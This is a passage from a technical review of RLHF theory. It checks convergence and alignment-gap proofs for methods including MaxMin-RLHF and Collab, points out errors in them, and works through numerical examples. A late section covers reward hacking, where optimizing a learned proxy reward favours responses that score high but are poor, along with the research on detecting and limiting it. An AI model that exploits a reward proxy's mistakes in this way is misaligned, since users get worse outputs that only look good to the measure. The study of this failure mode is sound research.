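The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the largest curvature L to the smallest curvature μ. With the best step size, the squared distance is multiplied by 1 − (μ/L)² at each step. A thousandfold reduction takes about 690 steps if L is ten times μ, but 6.9 million if L is a thousand times μ. The paper's separate bound on the objective gap shrinks only if L/μ is below about 1.62. This flaw can be fixed, because the bound on distance has no such limit and implies a bound on the gap.

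Some of the conditions can be checked on a real model, and most of these fail. The proof requires all eigenvalues of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy's probabilities change as the weights move in each direction, to be above a fixed positive number. Because the feature vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so the smallest of the d eigenvalues is at most 1/d. For a language model's output layer, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, since adding the same vector to every token's weights changes no probabilities. Fixing one token's weights would remove this redundancy, but not the 1/d limit. Wu and colleagues also derive a smoothness constant, but they acknowledge that it is too large to give a meaningful rate, so they assume a smaller one.

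The theorem also requires a much larger penalty than the experiments used. When βB is 1, it applies only if γ is above about 20, but γ was between 0.001 and 0.1 in the experiments closest to the theory, which trained only the final layer. At 0.1, the region covered by the theorem grows only from 0.174 to about 0.184. Even when only the final layer is trained, the model is log-linear only for one token at a time, because the normalizing totals for later tokens depend on the tokens already generated.

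The penalty may still help in practice. In the main tests, which fine-tuned the models by training small added matrices, Llama-3's win rate on UltraFeedback was 22% with DPO, 23% with SAIL and 34% with SAIL plus the penalty. SAIL's lead over DPO was much smaller than in the original paper. On Phi-3, the penalty doubled SAIL's win rate from 15% to 30%, but it also raised the loss rate from 25% to 30% and slightly worsened the average GPT-4 score. When only the final layer was trained, Llama-3's win rate was 5% with SAIL and 13% with a penalty of 0.1 added.

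## Bounds on the distance from the best policy

PARL, SAIL and their successors give results about training, such as how fast a gradient shrinks and how many samples that takes. MaxMin-RLHF and Collab instead bound how far a finished policy falls short of the best one. MaxMin-RLHF gives a lower bound on this shortfall when one reward model serves people who disagree, and Collab gives an upper bound when several ready-made models take turns generating a response.

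### One reward model for people who disagree

Suppose 80% of the people comparing responses belong to a majority that prefers A to B 75% of the time, and the remaining 20% prefer A 25% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues measure this kind of disagreement between groups by total variation distance. For a single pair of responses, that distance is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.5.

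Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's choices. With enough data, the fitted probability of preferring A approaches the average weighted by group size, which is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. This is 0.1 below the majority's probability of 0.75 and 0.4 above the minority's 0.25.

Lemma 1 translates the difference in probabilities into a difference in reward models. It assumes linear rewards, meaning that each response has a fixed vector of features, of length at most D, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Let φ* be the weights fitted to the pooled choices, φ_u the weights that fit group u alone, and η_u the group's share of the population. Then

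‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D.

With two groups, ε is the distance between them. If D is 1, the mismatch is at least 0.5 × 0.8 / 4 = 0.1 for the minority and 0.5 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.025 for the majority.

The proof has two steps. First, a group influences the average only in proportion to its share, so the average stays at least ε(1 − η_u) away from the group's own preferences. Second, the predicted probability changes by at most 4D per unit change in the weights, so a difference of 0.4 in probability requires the weights to differ by at least 0.1.

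The bound holds in this example but is loose. If A has the single feature 1 and B has −1, the actual mismatches are 0.86 and 0.24. Nearly all the looseness comes from the factor 4D. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds 1/4 and two feature vectors differ by at most 2D, so D/2 could replace 4D, which would raise the two bounds to 0.8 and 0.2.

Chakraborty and colleagues assume infinite data, which removes any error from fitting the reward to a finite sample. They also assume that a single reward model can reproduce the pooled choices exactly, which is usually impossible with more than two responses. For example, the majority might rank a third response, C, below B by the same margin as B below A, while the minority ranks all three in reverse order. The pooled population then prefers A to B 65% of the time, B to C 65% and A to C 74%, but a Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two figures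 must predict 78% for A over C.

The lemma requires ε to be positive, which is harder to satisfy with three or more groups. Here ε is the distance from group u to some other group, minus the largest distance from any remaining group to that other group. A group whose preferences lie midway between two others gets no guarantee. An earlier proof of the lemma contained a bug, and the acknowledgements thank Rui Yang and Han Zhao for finding it.

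### From the wrong reward to the wrong policy

Theorem 1 is about policies. The alignment gap for group u is the score of the group's own best policy minus the score of the RLHF policy, where the score is the group's reward minus the usual KL penalty. The printed bound is

gap ≥ λ / (64β²L) × ε(1 − η_u) / D²,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features and L is one divided by the smallest probability that the policies give to any response.

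Two steps in the printed proof fail. These objections come from working through the algebra, not from a published correction.

The first concerns a missing square. The proof derives a bound proportional to the squared mismatch, ‖φ* − φ_u‖², and then substitutes Lemma 1 without squaring all of it. The correct substitution gives ε²(1 − η_u)². Since ε(1 − η_u) is below 1, squaring makes it smaller, so the printed bound is too strong. In the example, the printed bound uses 0.4 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, but it should use 0.16 and 0.01.

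This can make the theorem false. Suppose the majority prefers A 50.1% of the time and the minority prefers it 49.9% of the time. Suppose also that β is 1 and the reference model writes each response half the time. The minority's true gap is then about 0.000005, but the printed bound requires it to be at least 0.000025.

The other faulty step replaces the difference between two policies' log-probabilities with the difference between their rewards, divided by β. This drops the normalizing total that the closed-form solution contains for each policy. Rewards of 2 and 1 for two responses lead to the same policy as rewards of 102 and 101, but this step would imply a large gap between the policies.

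A standard identity avoids both problems. Rearranging the closed-form solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, and substituting the result into the score gives

gap = β × KL(π_RLHF ‖ π_u*),

where π_u* is the best policy for group u. The KL divergence is zero only if the two policies are identical, so every group whose best policy differs from the RLHF policy has a positive gap. That is the qualitative claim of the theorem, and it needs neither linear rewards nor the constants λ and L. In the 75% and 25% example, with β at 1 and an even-handed reference model, the gap is 0.35 for the minority and 0.02 for the majority. The untrained reference model has a gap of 0.14 for both, so RLHF leaves the minority worse off than no training at all.

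The identity still holds if any other policy replaces π_RLHF. So the impossibility comes from giving everyone the same policy, no matter how many reward models were used to train it, and it also applies to the paper's remedy.

That remedy, the MaxMin algorithm, fits a separate reward model to each group. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits the models, and repeats. It then trains a single policy, at each step improving the score of the group that is currently worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues take this approach from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. If each group's two rewards average zero, the MaxMin policy in the example writes A and B equally often. The minority's gap falls from 0.35 to 0.14, while the majority's rises from 0.02 to 0.14. The average over all people rises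 from 0.09 to 0.14, so whether the MaxMin policy is an improvement depends on one's view of fairness.

The MaxMin policy depends on the condition that rewards average zero. Adding 10 to both of the minority's rewards fits the comparisons equally well, but the majority then always looks worst off, so the MaxMin policy becomes the majority's favourite. The algorithm needs a rule for putting different groups' rewards on one scale, and the printed version has none. The paper also does not prove that the algorithm converges or achieves any particular gap.

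The evidence for it is experimental. In a small test with GPT-2 writing film reviews, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced positive, short ones. This is an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups.

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating groups of annotators with opposite preferences, such as for answers an elementary school student could follow and answers only a PhD student could follow. A single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 0.704 when the groups were equal to 0.488 at a ratio of 2:1 and 0.42 at 10:1, which is worse than guessing. The policy trained with a single reward model also got worse by the PhD-level group's standard. It beat the original Tulu2-7B in 52% of comparisons when trained on equal groups, but in only 45%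 when trained at 10:1. The MaxMin policy beat the original in 60%. The 52% figure is the fairer baseline because the MaxMin training data also had equal groups. There were only 50 test prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Switching models at every token

Collab starts with several models that other developers have already aligned, each to its own reward, and a new target reward that may match none of those rewards. Because retraining is expensive, Chakraborty and colleagues instead use controlled decoding, choosing which model to follow at each token.

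The choice depends on a Q-function. Write s for the text so far and z for a possible next token. Q_j(s, z) is the average target reward of the finished response if z comes next and model j writes everything after it. The switching rule works like this:

1. Each model proposes its likeliest next tokens (ten in the experiments).
2. For each proposal, the algorithm estimates Q_j(s, z) and subtracts α times the KL divergence between model j's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model.
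3. It appends the token with the highest result, whichever model proposed it, and all the models continue from the longer text.

For example, suppose model 1 proposes a token with Q = 0.8 and a penalty of 0.1, and model 2 proposes one with Q = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.3. The algorithm takes model 1's token because its Q minus its penalty is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for model 2's token.

Chakraborty and colleagues compute Q_j as if model j will write the rest of the response, although the algorithm may well switch models again at the next token. An exact calculation would require planning over all future switches, which is infeasible for a language model. They call their substitute a "crude proxy".

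Their theorem bounds the difference in target reward between an ideal policy and Collab:

gap ≤ min over j of [δ_j + α KL(π_j ‖ π_ref)] + β KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref).

The first term, δ_j, is the largest difference, over all possible responses, between the target reward and the reward behind model j. It is small if at least one of the models was trained on a reward close to the target. The second term is the penalty from the switching rule. The third measures how far the ideal policy's complete responses, ρ*, are from the reference model's, where β is the penalty weight from the models' original training. Adding better models to the pool does not reduce this third term.

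The proof uses δ_j twice, once to get from the target reward to model j's reward and once to get back, but the printed theorem includes it only once. The bound should therefore start with 2δ_j. Nobody can calculate the bound for a real pool of models because the rewards behind them are hidden, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge.

The third term can dominate the bound. Suppose the ideal policy always writes one particular response of 100 tokens, and the reference model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.5. The KL divergence is then 69, and with β at 0.1 the term is 6.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 anyway, so a bound this large is uninformative.

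The theorem does not guarantee an improvement over the best single model, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that it does. The same argument applied to model j writing the entire response gives a bound of 2δ_j + β KL(ρ* ‖ ρ_ref), which is no larger than the one for Collab. A better reason to expect switching to help is that, with exact Q-functions and no penalty, the chosen token has at least as high a value as letting any one model finish the response, and later switches can only add to that value.

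The proof also assumes that each model is the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective with the same reference model. One of the tests pairs Zephyr with Starling, which started from different models. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of Collab that Koppel did not co-write, lists Mistral-7B as the starting point for Zephyr and OpenChat 3.5 for Starling.

The experiments cover seven set-ups, each with two models of about 7 billion parameters, on two dialogue datasets. Collab's average reward was up to 1.56 times that of the best earlier decoding method, but that multiple is hard to interpret because adding the same number to every reward would change it. GPT-4's judgments are easier to interpret. It rated Collab's responses as good as or better than the alternatives' in 50% to 74% of comparisons, depending on the set-up and the alternative. Switching between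 similar models gave poor results. In one printed example, both models work out 10 + 10 + 10 − 30 as −10, and Collab gets the correct answer, 0.

Estimating Q takes a lot of computation. The direct method is to have the model complete the response for every candidate at every token, then score each completion. With two models and ten candidates each, a 128-token response needs 2,560 completions, or about 160,000 generated tokens if each one runs to the end. Chakraborty and colleagues give no decoding times, but Xu and colleagues timed Transfer Q, which uses this method with a single model, when they tested GenARM. Even with completions cut to 20 tokens, Transfer Q took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens. GenARM took 7 seconds because its reward model scores each token directly. Later methods for balancing several objectives, such as *UniARM* (2026), build on that kind of token-level reward.

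### When the reward is only a proxy

Both theorems measure shortfalls in reward. MaxMin-RLHF uses the reward that best fits a group's choices, and Collab uses the target reward the user supplies. Neither reward is the same as what people want, so a policy with no gap could still be bad.

This objection predates both papers and applies to learned rewards in general. Stephen Casper and colleagues raised it in a 2023 survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argued that reward models can be poor proxies even when the human labels are correct, and that optimizing a poor proxy leads to reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting the proxy's mistakes. They also argued that one reward function cannot represent a diverse society, a claim that MaxMin-RLHF set out to prove the following year.

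If the learned reward were within some error e of the true reward for every response, the true gap could exceed the bound by at most 2e. But developers usually know only the average error on typical responses, and optimization favors untypical ones. Suppose quality rises steadily from 0 to 1 with the learned score, except that the top tenth of responses by score have zero quality. A random response has an average quality of 0.41. Picking the highest-scoring of three responses raises this to 0.49, but picking from ten lowers it to 0.29, and picking from 50 lowers it to almost zero.

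Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that this pattern is typical of a class of selection methods. As these methods optimize the learned reward more strongly, the true reward can change direction at most once. The theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is too strong, because the true reward may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Their remedy is to stop optimizing where the true reward peaks, and finding that point requires a set of responses with known true rewards.

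Real reward models show this rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model generate many answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and used a reward model to pick one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On a harder set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *HARVE* (2026) reports tests of eight open-source reward models against attacks in areas such as law and compliance, with severe failures in some categories. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that such failures are a structural consequence of optimizing proxies with capable models, rather than a quirk of particular training choices.

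One of theorists' two replies is pessimism, which means trusting a score less when the response is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses. When the network predicts poorly, the response is probably unlike those the reward model can judge, so the method lowers its score. They prove that, in a simplified linear setting with N candidates, the method's advantage over selection without this penalty grows at least as fast as √(log N), and its shortfall from the best candidate becomes negligible relative to that candidate's reward. They acknowledge that the proof's conditions are somewhat strong.

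In the experiments, pessimism kept accuracy on the mathematics problems at 81.1% with 512 candidates. On the varied reasoning tasks, which were unlike the network's training data, accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0% with the combined score. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking response gave 22.1%.

The other reply is to ask when people's judgments are enough to learn a good reward, instead of assuming one. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, point out that existing theory for inference-time methods starts from a reward model of given accuracy. Collab's theorem also takes the target reward as given. They study a simpler problem in which every response is either good or bad and the reference model writes a good one with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, 46 candidates are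 enough to include a good response 99% of the time, and the hard part is recognizing it.

They prove that this is learnable exactly when a quantity called the alignment dimension is finite. The alignment dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which every possible labeling of the pairs as good or bad agrees with some reward function under consideration. If there is no largest number, labels on any number of pairs can leave the next pair's label undetermined. The result requires the true reward to be among the functions under consideration. It also assumes training data that mark each response as acceptable or not, which is more information than a comparison between two responses provides.
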